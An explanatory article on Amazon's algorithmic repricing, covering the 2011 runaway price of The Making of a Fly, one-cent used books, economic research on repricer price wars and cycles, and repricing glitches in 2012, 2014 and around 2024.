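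One reader of Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* pointed out that when only a few copies exist and a professor assigns the book, the cheap ones sell first and the expensive seller then makes the larger profit. Others wondered whether one company owned both shops and ran them as a bargain brand and a premium brand, in which case the bots would not have been independent. They suspected this mainly because a seller as large as bordeebook seemed unlikely to pay attention to one as small as profnath. But a repricer can follow a rival's price whatever the rival's size, and profnath had the only other new copy on the page.

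The software the two sellers used is also unknown. Two people wrote about a product called Monsoon, but neither connected it to this book. A participant in the MetaFilter discussion had heard from a friend in the trade that Monsoon dominated online bookselling. A bookseller writing in Rare Book Monthly had warned, when Monsoon was new, that its automatic pricing could create "a marketplace nightmare".

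### The price falls to $106.23

The price peaked on April 18. On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program, still following the same rule, multiplied that by 1.27059 and set its price at $134.97.

If profnath's rule had run as usual that day, it would have set a price of about $23.66 million. Something else must have intervened, but Eisen says only that "somebody ultimately noticed". Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, states that profnath noticed, and Wired also credits profnath, but neither offers evidence. Amazon may have contacted the seller.

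The simpler explanation for the drop to $106.23 is that a person typed in the new price, but profnath's program may have made the change by itself, without anyone noticing the problem. This could have happened if the program followed the cheapest rival and a third seller briefly listed a new copy of the fly book at about $106.41, though there is no record of such a copy. When one MetaFilter reader offered a book for $20 beside copies at $200, one of the others would be down to $19.99 by the next day.

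News coverage did not end the episode. According to the introduction to Gregory's article, Eisen's post appeared on April 22 and CNN's report on April 25, both after the price fell. A private tip is still possible, because Eisen had sent a screenshot to Lawrence, the book's author, and had discussed the prices with other people.

The price soon rose again, though apparently not through the same loop. Somebody had probably changed a rule or entered a price. On April 23 Anderson found the book at $237.19. Under the old rules, bordeebook's price would have risen from $134.97 to about $171, $217 and $275, and profnath's would have been just below bordeebook's previous price each time, so neither seller would have charged $237.19. That afternoon a MetaFilter reader saw a price of almost $1,000, a rise that would have taken the old loop about six days.

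By then only one seller of new copies was left, so the loop could not continue. TeleRead identified that seller as profnath, at $976.98, and found that bordeebook had moved to the used listings. TeleRead could not tell whether bordeebook had sold its new copy or had switched listings to break the loop. Another MetaFilter reader found an unrelated book in profnath's shop at $956.98. The similar prices suggest that the shop had a usual high price for books without competition.

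Nobody reported a sale at the inflated prices, and according to Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly*, there is no reason to think there was one. When that article appeared, Amazon had eight new copies, the cheapest at $86.80. A seller not involved in the 2011 episode was asking $7,000.

### Other absurd prices

Eisen thought it "impossible" that the laboratory had stumbled on the only spiral of this kind. People have since reported many absurd prices, but a single high price is weak evidence of a loop. The fly book case was convincing because Eisen recorded two prices repeatedly and found the same two ratios each time. None of the other cases below has such a record.

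The highest of these prices appeared earlier, in January 2010, when Brian Klug ordered a Discovery Channel CD-ROM for Windows 98 listed at almost $3 billion to see what would happen. Amazon accepted the order, then cancelled it without charging him, as Tom's Guide's *Man Buys $3 Billion CD-ROM on Amazon* reported. Consumerist's *Man Buys $3 Billion CD-ROM On Amazon* (2010) suggested that the price was a data error like one that had recently produced Visa charges of $23 quadrillion.

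However, Consumerist gives the price as $2,875,934,133.57, while Tom's Guide gives it as $2,904,980,000. The lower figure is within $4,000 of 99 percent of the higher one. A repricer that undercut a rival by 1 percent would produce this gap, so software may well have set at least one of the prices. But an undercutting rule cannot explain how the price reached billions, and nobody recorded it climbing, so a feedback loop is only a suspicion here.

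According to Consumerist's *$3 Billion CD Followup* (2010), Amazon had several procedures for catching prices that were too low but none for prices that were too high, and planned to work on that. Fifteen months later, any changes Amazon had made did not stop *The Making of a Fly* from staying above $1 million for at least ten days.

Eisen's post led readers to search for more examples. One commenter found a paperback of the actress Lana Turner's autobiography at $900 million, and the blog The Late Age of Print saved a picture of the listing on April 30, 2011. Readers of Techdirt found a copy of Aldous Huxley's *Point Counter Point* at the same price and another book at $600 million. No one showed that a feedback loop had caused any of these prices. One reader noticed that the most expensive books all came from a single bookseller, which suggests a fault or a policy at that shop. A loop could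 still have raised the prices, because a high price can remain after the rival listing that helped drive it up is gone.

In 2018 the New York Times reporter David Streitfeld looked into a used romance novel, Deborah MacGillivray's *One Snowy Knight*, on sale for $2,630.52 while other copies cost as little as 99 cents. Much of his report, reprinted by The New Daily as *Amazon’s curious case of the $2600 used paperback* (2018), points to deliberate overpricing, and none of it shows a loop. Red Rhino, one of the shops selling the novel, charged around $600 for every book on the first few pages of its storefront, from *Fahrenheit 451* to *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Another shop charged exactly $691 for quite a few titles. Runaway loops would leave different prices on different books, because the loops would start at different times and prices.

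Peter Andrews, a former Amazon employee, told Streitfeld that high prices appeal to sellers because one who lists a $10 book at $610 needs only one buyer to make $600. Amazon's own page sometimes favored such listings. For example, it put Red Rhino's $664 copy of a John Sladek mystery in the Buy Box when other sellers had copies from $30. Amazon said that the examples the Times had shown it were errors and that it had removed them.

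The book trade was less inclined to suspect a scheme. *Thoughts on Amazon’s $2630.52 Bodice Ripper*, from the old-book search site viaLibri, says the cause was "almost certainly" imperfect repricing algorithms and doubts that anyone buys at such prices. This explanation may be right for the $2,630.52 copy, which had a non-standard price and competitors on the same page, but it fits Red Rhino's many $600 books less well.

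There are also innocent reasons for a very high price. Fortune (2020) quotes Patrick Campbell of the pricing consultancy ProfitWell as saying that algorithmic prices can go "a little nutty" when a supplier runs low on stock. It also discusses placeholder pricing, in which a seller that has run out sets a price nobody will pay instead of taking the listing down. Commenters at Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) add that sellers sometimes paste a stock number into the price column. They also say that some programs include an arbitrary overseas shipping charge in the price, which can turn a $3 packet of hot chocolate into a $300 one.

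A 2021 New York Times article, excerpted in beSpacific's *What Happened to Amazon’s Bookstore?*, described another cluster of high prices. John Boland had published a thriller, *Hominid*, at $15, and three sellers were offering it for $907, $930 and $987. Prices that close together suggest that the sellers, or their programs, were looking at one another's prices. But one day's prices aren't enough to tell whether each seller had copied a high price once or the three were still pushing it up.

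The best candidate for a second loop is the book that prompted the Language Log discussion in December 2022. Amazon listed it at $33,634.25, and another site listed it at $17.76. A reader found a second copy on the same Amazon listing priced less than a dollar below the first, as if one program were undercutting the other by a small fixed amount. Another reader looked up the price history and found that the book had cost about $11 until November 2020, when it jumped to $850, and that it reached about $38,000 in July 2021.

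A pasted stock number could explain one jump, and a rival's repricer could then have settled just below it, but this explains the repeated rises less well. One commenter suggested a variant of Eisen's guess in which neither seller owns the book, and each plans to buy it from the other and adds 10 percent. The gain would then be 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the price would double about every 3.6 rounds. The price history that the reader found does not separate the two sellers' prices, so it cannot confirm this.

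## Used books priced at one cent

The fly book's price rose because one seller's markup outweighed the other's undercut. When every seller wants to be the cheapest, the same kind of loop pushes prices down, and on Amazon they can fall to one cent, the lowest price the site accepts. Many common used books reached that price. In *Why Would Anyone Sell Books for a Penny on Amazon?*, Ellis describes a shopper finding dozens of copies of a book at a penny each. Dealers did not necessarily choose that price, because a repricer without a higher floor will follow the cheapest listing down to one cent.

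Suppose two sellers each list a copy at $10, and their repricers take turns undercutting each other by one cent. With one cut every 15 minutes, the price reaches $0.01 after 999 cuts, or about 10.4 days. Larger cuts speed up the fall. Channable's *The Bol.com Repricer* describes an undercutting rule for Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. The rule lowers prices below 20 euros by 10 cents at a time, and higher prices by 0.5 percent, until the seller has the best offer or the price reaches the seller's minimum. Without that minimum, two such programs working at the same pace could take a book from 10 euros to 10 cents in 99 cuts, or about a day.

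When only two sellers compete, a price floor set by one keeps both prices up. If A's bot stops at $4, B's stops at $3.99. When many sellers compete, almost all of them need a floor, because any two without one will undercut each other to a penny while the rest stay at their own minimums. This fits what the buyer of a one-cent book reported on History of Information, where several copies cost a penny and others cost $20 or more.

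That buyer supposed that one dealer had listed the book at a cent and others had joined in. Bots that match the lowest price, instead of undercutting it, would indeed get there in a single step. Without price records for individual books it is hard to know which route was more common. (Software errors have also sent prices to a penny, but suddenly and on all kinds of goods.)

The number of copies matters too, because each sale removes a cheap copy from the page. If few remain, the bots soon have only expensive rivals to follow. In *Why are some books so cheap on Amazon*, David Farquhar, a former Amazon bookseller, says old bestsellers are the most common penny books. One of Farquhar's own books also sold for a penny for a while, but its price partly recovered when old computers became a popular hobby.

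### What a penny sale earned

A buyer of a penny book paid about $4 because Amazon added a standard shipping charge, part of which it passed on to the seller. The first column below uses Farquhar's figures for about 2005. The second uses Farquhar's postage for 2020 and keeps the other costs the same.

| | About 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the book | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Shipping allowance from Amazon | $2.99 | $2.99 |
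| Postage | −$1.75 | −$2.75 |
| Mailer, paper and tape | −$0.28 | −$0.28 |
| Cost of the book | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Left for the seller | $0.87 | −$0.13 |

Farquhar lists no commission, so the $2.99 was presumably what remained after Amazon's cut. Chen and colleagues report that Amazon charged a $1.35 closing fee on each book in 2015. Subtracting that fee from a $3.99 shipping charge is a less generous assumption, but it gives a similar answer, leaving the 2005 seller with about 50 cents.

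To make penny sales work, Farquhar bought in the last hours of book sales and estate sales, when a bag of books cost a dollar or two, and looked for popular paperbacks light enough to post cheaply. The sales also brought him ratings and a few regular customers. ThriftBooks does something similar on an industrial scale. According to Retail Dive, it buys books by the pound from charity shops, sorts them in eight warehouses, and may change a price every few minutes.

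The one-cent price was much less absurd than it looked, because buyers also paid a fixed shipping charge that brought the total to about $4. That was a little more than it cost to find, pack and post a book. Sellers couldn't lower the shipping charge, so they competed by cutting the price of the book until it reached the one-cent minimum. A dealer with higher costs would lose money on each sale, but one like Farquhar could keep selling at that price for years.

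### How repricers behave in the data

Research on repricers provides little direct evidence about penny books. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded used items. But the research shows how often bots undercut competitors and how far they lower prices.

Chen and colleagues recorded prices every 25 minutes and inferred from them which sellers were using software. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price had changed at least 20 times and rose and fell with the lowest rival price, the second-lowest or Amazon's (a rank correlation of at least 0.7). They could not confirm that these sellers used software, and a person diligently changing prices by hand could have met the same criteria.

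Of the 543 sellers Chen and colleagues found, 426 tracked the lowest price and 176 tracked Amazon's; some tracked both. About 70 percent of those who tracked the lowest price stayed within $1 of it. Yet following the lowest price did not necessarily drive it down. One seller was willing to go as low as $12 but charged up to 40 percent more than that most of the time, because the two rivals it matched did too. Chen and colleagues saw no runaway prices in their data, but they had chosen best-selling products, so they would have missed a loop between two sellers of an obscure book.

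Whether bots raise or lower prices seems to depend on the number of competitors. Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, followed about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com for more than two months. Prices were particularly high where two algorithms faced each other and the number of sellers was moderate. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers competed fiercely and lowered the price in Bol.com's Buy Box. They also lowered prices where they had no competitors. Wieting and Sapi's explanation is that managers with thousands of products cannot adjust each price by hand, so software corrects prices that were higher than was good for the seller.

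Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, find that on Amazon, more use of algorithms goes with lower prices where searching takes shoppers a lot of effort. They attribute this to the algorithms also learning to bid less for ads, which lowers sellers' costs.

The most detailed evidence is in economist Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which uses the records of a company that reprices products for Amazon sellers. The records contain 1.3 billion price notifications for about 860,000 products from August 2018 to March 2020. Sellers who switched on a repricer lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

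The timing suggests that much of the fall in market prices was a response by rivals. Musolff finds that the Buy Box price had not been falling noticeably in the two weeks before the switch. On the day of the switch, the seller's own price was already about 7 percent lower, but the Buy Box price had not moved. The Buy Box price was about 6 percent lower after 30 days and about 9 percent lower after 60. This resembles the early stages of the penny books' slow fall in price, though most of these sellers had set minimum prices.

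### Rules that raise the price again

Repricing companies had an obvious reason to look for a way out, since a tool that starts price wars is hard to sell. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, surveyed 185 repricing tools from 130 firms. Minimum and maximum prices are standard settings. Some tools undercut rivals by a small step and, at regular intervals, "reset" the price to a high level. (One tool's example rule is to charge 5 euros more than the cheapest competitor. If the only two sellers of a product both used it, they would raise the price by 5 euros at every step until one reached a ceiling.)

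A reset works because an undercutting bot follows its rival's price up as well as down. If A's bot jumps from $12 back to $20 and there is no other seller, B's bot moves to just under $20, and the two start undercutting each other again. A's owner loses some sales before B's bot reacts, so the best time to reset is when few people are shopping. In Musolff's data, sellers with daily cycles reset almost exclusively between 1 and 9 a.m. Chicago time, mostly around 4 a.m.

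The result is a sawtooth cycle like the one in the IBM simulations, although here the owners program the jump. On the median product with a daily cycle, the price moved by about a quarter of its average level. On one running shoe sold by Amazon and one other seller, the cycle lasted 1.67 hours and moved the price by only 10 cents. The other seller undercut Amazon, Amazon matched its price, and at the bottom Amazon raised its price first. The other seller's margin is more worrying than the 10-cent swing. It was about 35 percent at the average price, although both sold the identical shoe and textbook price competition would have pushed the margin close to zero.

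When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. After an initial fall of 9.67 percent, such a rise would return the market price almost exactly to where it started (0.903 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006). The two estimates come from different sets of products, so the match may be a coincidence. But the measured increase is much smaller than a rise to a monopoly price would be.

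The monopoly price comes from Musolff's model, in which two sellers have no costs and the cheaper one sells 20 − *p* units at price *p*. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100. One seller's bot always undercuts by $1. The other seller's bot does the same until the price falls to a level its owner has chosen, then stops undercutting and jumps to a higher price, also chosen by the owner. The second seller loses some sales at each jump, so it benefits from a long cycle with fewer jumps, but a short cycle keeps the price nearer to $10, where profit is highest. The best compromise is to let the price fall from $16 to $4 and then jump back. Profit is $64 at both ends, and the average price on the way down is $10, the monopoly price. Together the sellers earn 88 percent of what a monopolist would.

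For half of each cycle, buyers therefore pay more than a monopolist would charge. Stopping the downward price spiral this way can leave buyers worse off than ordinary competition would, even if the two owners never contact each other.

However, the model needs one seller of each kind. Two undercutters drive each other down to cost, like the penny sellers. So do two resetters, because each gains by setting a range just below the other's. If a share *γ* of sellers undercut and the rest reset, and sellers meet in random pairs, Musolff shows that the average price is

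[1 − 2*γ*(1 − *γ*)] × cost + 2*γ*(1 − *γ*) × monopoly price

The factor 2*γ*(1 − *γ*) is the share of mixed pairs. It is at most one half, so the marketplace's average price is at most halfway between cost and the monopoly price. In one of Musolff's simulated markets, about 79 percent of sellers undercut in the long run, which puts the average about a third of the way from cost to the monopoly price. This was still well above the prices that sellers in the simulation charged before they had repricers.

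Musolff also finds that cycling was relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer. The test for a cycle required at least seven downward steps and a run of at least four cycles, so it missed many real ones. In a separate price history of 10,000 best-sellers, both price wars and cycles became more common after Amazon introduced price notifications in 2013.

Newer tools may not need to reset at all. The Sling's *How Algorithms on Amazon “Look to Raise Prices 24/7”* collects advertisements for repricers that promise to avoid price wars. One matches the Buy Box price and then raises its own. Another checks after each increase whether it still holds the Buy Box and backs down if it doesn't. The Sling argues that this works because Amazon rotates the Buy Box among similar offers. A seller who matches a rival at $12.50 will get a turn anyway, so undercutting gains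 it less. The argument is plausible, but advertisements show what sellers are being promised, and they are weak evidence of what buyers end up paying. (Amazon made its own attempt to lift prices that matching had left stuck, known as Project Nessie.)

### Whether penny books survive

Resets, in which a seller raises its price sharply to draw rivals up, probably did little to raise the price of penny books. Musolff points out that if several bots undercut the lowest price, they keep following one another, so a seller who jumps to a high price is left there alone. A reset is especially unlikely to work on a book with dozens of copies listed at a penny.

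Rising costs had a larger effect. By Farquhar's figures, postage rose by about a dollar between 2005 and 2020, while Amazon raised its shipping allowance for books only once. Farquhar raised the minimum price and eventually left the business. E-books may also have reduced the supply of cheap paperbacks, though Farquhar is unsure by how much.

Penny sellers could not undercut sellers who used Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA). An FBA seller could list a book at $3.99 with free shipping for Amazon Prime members, one cent less than the $4.00 total for a penny book. The penny seller could not match this because the price was already at the one-cent minimum and the shipping charge was fixed. FBA also brought in new dealers. Publishers Weekly's *The Evolution of Online Book Arbitrage* (2018) describes people with no shop, and sometimes no interest in books, who buy stock at thrift stores and library sales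 to resell through Amazon's warehouses. Competition from these dealers presumably made it harder to buy a full bag of books for a dollar.

Amazon's fees have since made penny sales unprofitable for small dealers. A seller in the forum thread *Amazon collects shipping fee from customer but I pay for my shipping* explains that Amazon takes 15 percent of the combined price and shipping, plus $1.80. That leaves $1.60 from a $4.00 total, over a dollar less than the postage alone in 2020. With Farquhar's other costs included, the seller would need to charge about $1.81 for the book to break even. Another seller, answering *How do I figure out Amazon fees for selling used books?*, recommends a minimum of around ten dollars. Postage is still going up, and USPS's *U.S. Postal Service Recommends New Prices for July* (2026) proposed an increase of about 4.8 percent for mailing services.

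There seems to be no recent count of penny listings. Farquhar described them as less common but not extinct. A few may remain because Amazon now lets professional sellers set their own shipping rates for books, so a dealer can still charge one cent for the book and recover the cost through postage. Other dealers can include the postage in the price. ThriftBooks told Retail Dive that its customers could get a book delivered for $4, almost exactly what a penny book used to cost with postage.

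## Faults that sent Amazon prices to pennies

Since 2012, at least three errors have cut the prices of toys, electronics and mattresses to pennies or close to it, often with free delivery. The sellers lost nearly everything the goods were worth, whereas a seller of penny books could still earn a little because the buyer also paid about $4 for postage. The prices fell within minutes or hours on many sellers' listings at once, which suggests a shared fault in a tool or data feed more than two rivals undercutting each other.

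### Appeagle, July 2012

On July 17, 2012, the repricing company Appeagle released an update to the software that set its clients' prices on Amazon.com and Buy.com. The update left about 5 percent of clients, fewer than 100 sellers, without properly set minimum and maximum prices, and the prices of their listings fell to one cent. Zee Mehler, Appeagle's chief marketing officer, told Digital Commerce 360 that the company had released the update too quickly and should have tested it more thoroughly.

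The penny prices lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for missing price floors alone to explain them. Bots undercutting each other by a cent at a time, as on the penny books, would have needed days. The software more likely sent the one-cent price in a single step. The update could have caused this by setting the price limits themselves to a cent or to zero, though Mehler did not say whether it did.

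Within those fifteen minutes, some of the affected sellers' competitors noticed and ordered the one-cent goods, in some cases by the dozen. Amazon cancelled the FBA orders, which its own warehouses were due to ship, and Appeagle helped its clients stop most of the others. Appeagle also asked buyers to return goods that had already shipped, and gave its clients credits totalling less than $25,000 for what nobody could recover. If close to 100 sellers shared that sum, they received an average of about $250 each. This is Appeagle's own account, but its clients seem to have lost less than the sellers in the next episode.

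### RepricerExpress, December 12, 2014

RepricerExpress, a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold a repricer to businesses on Amazon's British site and elsewhere. On a Friday evening two weeks before Christmas, the repricer cut the prices of thousands of clients' products to 1p. Most of the times below come from the company's emails to clients, which appear in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), and from statements by its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*.

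| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, about 19:00 | Clients' prices fall to 1p |
| About 20:00 | RepricerExpress stops sending wrong prices |
| 21:33 | The company tells clients it is still looking for the cause |
| 22:30 | It has asked Amazon to acknowledge that its software was at fault |
| 23:08 | It is replacing the wrong prices with the ones clients first imported |
| Early Saturday | It has replaced most of them |
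| Saturday and Sunday | Amazon's warehouses ship 1p orders |
| Monday afternoon | Sellers report that Amazon is still shipping them |
| By Wednesday | Amazon has told sellers that it will not compensate them |

RepricerExpress stopped sending new errors after an hour, which press reports usually give as the length of the fault, but many listings kept the 1p price after 20:00. In Expert Reviews' *Amazon price glitch sees thousands of goods sold for 1p*, a mattress seller reports more than 3,500 orders in just under three hours.

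Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games as MB Homewares, learned that all his listings were priced at a penny when a competitor phoned to ask whether he knew. *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* (Neate, 2014) reports that he had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour, some for 50 or 100 copies of an item. He took the shop offline at once, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 worth of orders as dispatched. Daniel Pizzey of Baby Best Buy, a baby clothing company, described 30 to 40 orders a minute and put the loss at £25,000 to £30,000.

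Amazon's fees added to the losses. In City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*, Mehboob Rasool, who sells furniture and electrical goods, says that buyers took 12,000 products and that Amazon charged about £4,800 in fees, or 40p a product. At 1p each, the products would have brought in £120.

The most exact figures come from the video game retailer Go2Games, whose staff were at their Christmas party when the prices fell. Over the weekend Amazon shipped 220 of its orders, and customers paid £146.59 for goods worth £10,990.78. The company would have lost well over £350,000 if every order had gone out, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

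That agrees with Amazon's statement that it cancelled the "vast majority" of orders, but Amazon wasn't solely responsible for limiting the loss. Craig Constantinides, chief executive of Go2Games, said the company could have lost more than £300,000 if it had kept more stock in Amazon's warehouses. The company would presumably have packed much of the saved stock itself.

All these figures come from the sellers, several of whom were considering legal action. The figures may also mix the retail value of the goods with what the sellers had paid for them. Le Corre put the stock ordered at £50,000 to £100,000 but admitted that he could not work out the amount.

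The total is even less certain. The widely repeated figures of up to 75 million items and about 2,000 sellers come from Feedvisor, which gave them to Business Insider for *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*. Feedvisor competed with RepricerExpress, so it had reason to make the fault look large. Its blog post of December 14, Ben-David's *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (2014), mentions only "hundreds" of sellers. The larger figures also work out to an average of 37,500 items per seller, whereas Le Corre, one of the worst-hit sellers to speak to the press, had about 300 product lines at 1p. Feedvisor may have counted every unit in stock, or every product its rival's clients had ever listed.

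### Why the orders shipped

Sellers who packed their own parcels could cancel mispriced orders. One such seller, commenting on ChannelX, noticed a wrong price by luck and set the stock of the affected items to zero. The seller wrote that the goods would not have shipped anyway, because the packing team checked the price on every order. Amazon's warehouses did not check prices and shipped FBA orders overnight.

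Delivery speed also seems to have mattered. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* cites reports that Amazon cancelled many FBA orders but shipped the priority and two-day ones. Amazon told City A.M. that it could not cancel orders it had already shipped or charged to the customer. Sellers disputed that it had done all it could before then. Lora Von Bury, a seller who had phoned Amazon within an hour, said on Facebook that when she reached an employee 50 hours later, he could stop only two of her 30 remaining orders.

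In 2012, by contrast, Amazon managed to cancel the FBA orders from the Appeagle fault. That fault affected fewer than 100 sellers for 15 minutes on a Tuesday in July. The 2014 fault happened on a Friday night, in the season when sellers keep the most stock in Amazon's warehouses.

Cancelling orders could also hurt a seller's standing on Amazon. Amazon normally expects sellers to cancel no more than 2.5 percent of orders before shipping. It promised not to penalise anyone for these cancellations, but it could not stop disappointed buyers from leaving bad reviews. Envy Boutique Outlet, which had averaged 4.5 stars over the previous year, received three one-star reviews that Friday. Another seller told EcommerceBytes that some sellers had already lost the Buy Box because of bad feedback.

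Amazon refused to reimburse sellers for the goods that had shipped. Derry Daily's *Derry company in more trouble over 1p Amazon pricing error* (2014) quotes an email in which Amazon's seller support told Go2Games that there would be no reimbursements "as of now" and referred it to RepricerExpress, the maker of the software. RepricerExpress had not offered compensation either. Manchester Digital's *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch* reports that sellers who had hired lawyers worried that RepricerExpress, which worked from offices above a pub, would collapse if it had to pay.

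The law firm Edwin Coe, in *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses*, thought sellers had some legal arguments. The software licence excluded liability for lost business profits, but a court might not enforce that exclusion. Sellers might also reclaim the goods from buyers, because English law treats a contract as void when one side makes a mistake about the price and the other must have realised it. This argument looks strong for a mattress sold at 1p, but it would be hard to use against hundreds of buyers who each had a few board games. Go2Games asked its customers for help, and some returned their purchases for a refund.

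### Whether 2014 was a feedback loop

Fortune reported at the time, without naming a source, that the software had generated "a self-reinforcing loop" in which it repriced goods down to a penny. RepricerExpress said only that a problem had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon. Two days later the company was still looking for the cause, and it does not seem to have published an explanation since.

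The speed of the fall is evidence against a feedback loop between rival bots. A board game normally priced at £12.99 would need 1,298 one-penny cuts to reach 1p. If Amazon's limit of one update every 20 minutes already applied in 2014, each bot could have changed its price about three times in the hour. To reach 1p in three changes, a bot would have to cut the price by about 91 percent each time, a rule no sensible seller would choose. One client wrote that everything had dropped to 1p "at about 7pm", which suggests a single step.

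A second difficulty with the loop explanation is that price floors should have stopped a loop. RepricerExpress was meant never to price below a client's minimum, but as Practical Ecommerce pointed out, that safeguard failed. The tool itself had therefore malfunctioned, whether or not a loop followed. A loop also would not have affected products whose other sellers set their prices by hand, but some clients saw prices fall across their whole inventory at once.

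Other repricing companies have described errors that would produce this pattern. SellerLogic's *Amazon Price Glitch* mentions software for selling on several sites that overwrites the correct price with a default of 0.01 when its records no longer match. Nobody has shown that this happened at RepricerExpress.

Fortune could still be right in a narrower sense, since a faulty repricer can form a feedback loop with itself. This happened in April 2018 at Informed, formerly called Appeagle. According to Informed Repricer's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), a small change meant to speed up the software left the client's identity blank when the program looked up who held the Buy Box. The program therefore did not detect that its own client already held it, and kept cutting the price to beat a nonexistent rival until it reached the client's minimum.

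About 200 clients were affected. Two patches failed, and the engineers took most of a week to correct every price, but the minimums held, so no seller sold goods for a penny. This kind of loop was slower and less damaging than the 2014 fault. On the available evidence, a shared fault that directly sent prices of 1p explains the 2014 incident at least as well as a loop does, and it explains the speed better.

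### The false delivery charge, probably 2024

In the third episode the error apparently came from Amazon. The evidence is British sellers' own accounts on Amazon's forums. Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf, in *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, reported that FBA stock was selling for 70 to 90 percent less than it should and that business customers had bought all of it. Other sellers soon traced the problem to Amazon's data feed, which was adding a delivery charge of £4.49, or in some cases £2.99, to FBA offers that had no such charge.

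The posts are undated. The main thread was online by April 2025, and 2024 is the most likely year. (A seller in another undated thread recalled that Amazon's repricing had gone "a bit crazy last year", but that may have been a different event.)

A repricer usually compares the total that a buyer would pay, so it works out the price of the item like this:

item price = intended total − delivery charge

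In *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, Seller_WBZqB97UO8Unv saw stock listed at "9.99 +4.49". A repricer set to a total of £9.99 would cut the item price to £5.50 to offset the postage charge. Since the buyer did not pay that charge, the seller would receive £4.49 too little.

Because the cut was a fixed amount, it hurt sellers of cheap goods most. It took 15 percent off a £30 product, but 70 percent off one that cost £6.41 and 90 percent off one that cost £4.99. The sellers who reported falls of 70 to 90 percent were probably selling things for about £5 or £6.

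Price floors did not necessarily help. One seller who used the repricer Informed responded to the fault by adding £4.49 to every minimum price. This suggests that the tool applied the minimum to the item price plus a £4.49 charge that nobody paid. With a minimum of £8, it would have allowed an item price of £3.51.

The sellers named three competing tools, Informed, Bqool and Repricer.com (formerly RepricerExpress). Three companies are unlikely to introduce the same error on the same afternoon, so the fault was almost certainly in the data they shared. In *Possible Pricing Error*, Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S had no repricer running but still found a £9.99 product priced at £1.26. That seller traced the problem to Amazon's own button for matching the Featured Offer.

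Some of these falls were larger than the false charge. A Bqool user reported selling £6 items for 67p, although a cut of £4.49 would have left them at £1.51. One possible explanation is that the fault and a feedback loop worked together. A seller in the same thread complained that the charge kept moving on and off listings. Suppose A and B match each other at £9.99, and the charge appears on A's offer alone:

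1. A's bot cuts the item to £5.50. B's bot reads the same feed, sees a total of £9.99 and does nothing.
2. The charge disappears. If B's bot runs before A's can recover, it sees A at £5.50 and follows.
3. The charge returns. A's bot now aims for a total of £5.50 and cuts the item to £1.01.

Matching bots keep whatever price they are given, so each appearance of the charge could push their prices lower. The forum posts don't contain enough prices to show whether this happened.

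Sellers noticed the problem at about 15:30, and the Bqool user's losses came mostly between 17:00 and 18:00. That user made more than 300 sales and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each after fees, roughly £600 to £900 in total. The user then had to buy new stock. Another seller found that the fault had repriced nearly a quarter of its products.

Repricer.com's developers raised the problem with Amazon but could not tell clients when it would be fixed, so sellers protected themselves. The Bqool user switched off the repricer and uploaded prices every 30 minutes until 22:00. Others closed their listings or raised their minimum prices, which made some products too expensive to sell. As in 2014, sellers expected to receive nothing for FBA orders that had shipped. The Bqool user predicted that Amazon and Bqool would blame each other.

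Repricers had trouble with delivery charges before this. A seller commenting on ChannelX (2019) complained that wrong data from Amazon had been making a repricer charge £5.99 too little for about 20 minutes at a time.

A repricing company cannot simply ignore a strange delivery charge, because it can't tell from Amazon's feed alone whether the charge is real. In September 2017, the feed began to show unusual delivery charges on goods that sellers shipped themselves. Informed Repricer took about six hours from the first complaint to decide to stop repricing, according to its *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017). Its engineers then discovered that the charges were live on Amazon's site and that buyers would pay them. Lowering the item prices had been correct, and Informed turned the repricer back on.

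### What Amazon's price limits catch

In the week before the RepricerExpress fault, Amazon UK told sellers that from January 14, 2015, they could no longer opt out of all its pricing-error checks at once. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product. For any product without these limits, Amazon would apply default rules and deactivate the listing when it detected a possible error.

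Some RepricerExpress clients may have had the existing checks turned off on December 12. In a statement after the fault, Doherty urged sellers not to deactivate Amazon's pricing alerts.

The new rule is well suited to an error like the one in 2014, because a 1p price on a £12.99 board game is far below any minimum its seller would choose. Amazon applies the limit after the repricer has sent its price, so the limit can work even when the repricer fails to apply its own. It can also work whether the bad price came from a loop, a faulty update or a typing mistake. The maximum should also stop an upward spiral like the fly book's, provided somebody has set it sensibly.

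This protection is weaker if the repricer can also change Amazon's limits. Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might reserve those fields for sellers, but Amazon now tells developers to set the limits through their own software. Appeagle's fault in 2012 was an error in clients' minimum and maximum prices, and a similar error today could send Amazon bad limits along with the bad price.

Errors that stay within the limits also get through. The false delivery charge cut the price of a £30 product by only 15 percent, and few sellers would set a minimum so close to the normal price. It is harder to explain why the checks did not stop the falls of 70 to 90 percent on cheaper goods. Those sellers may have set very low minimums, or Amazon's checks may have counted the false charge as part of the price.

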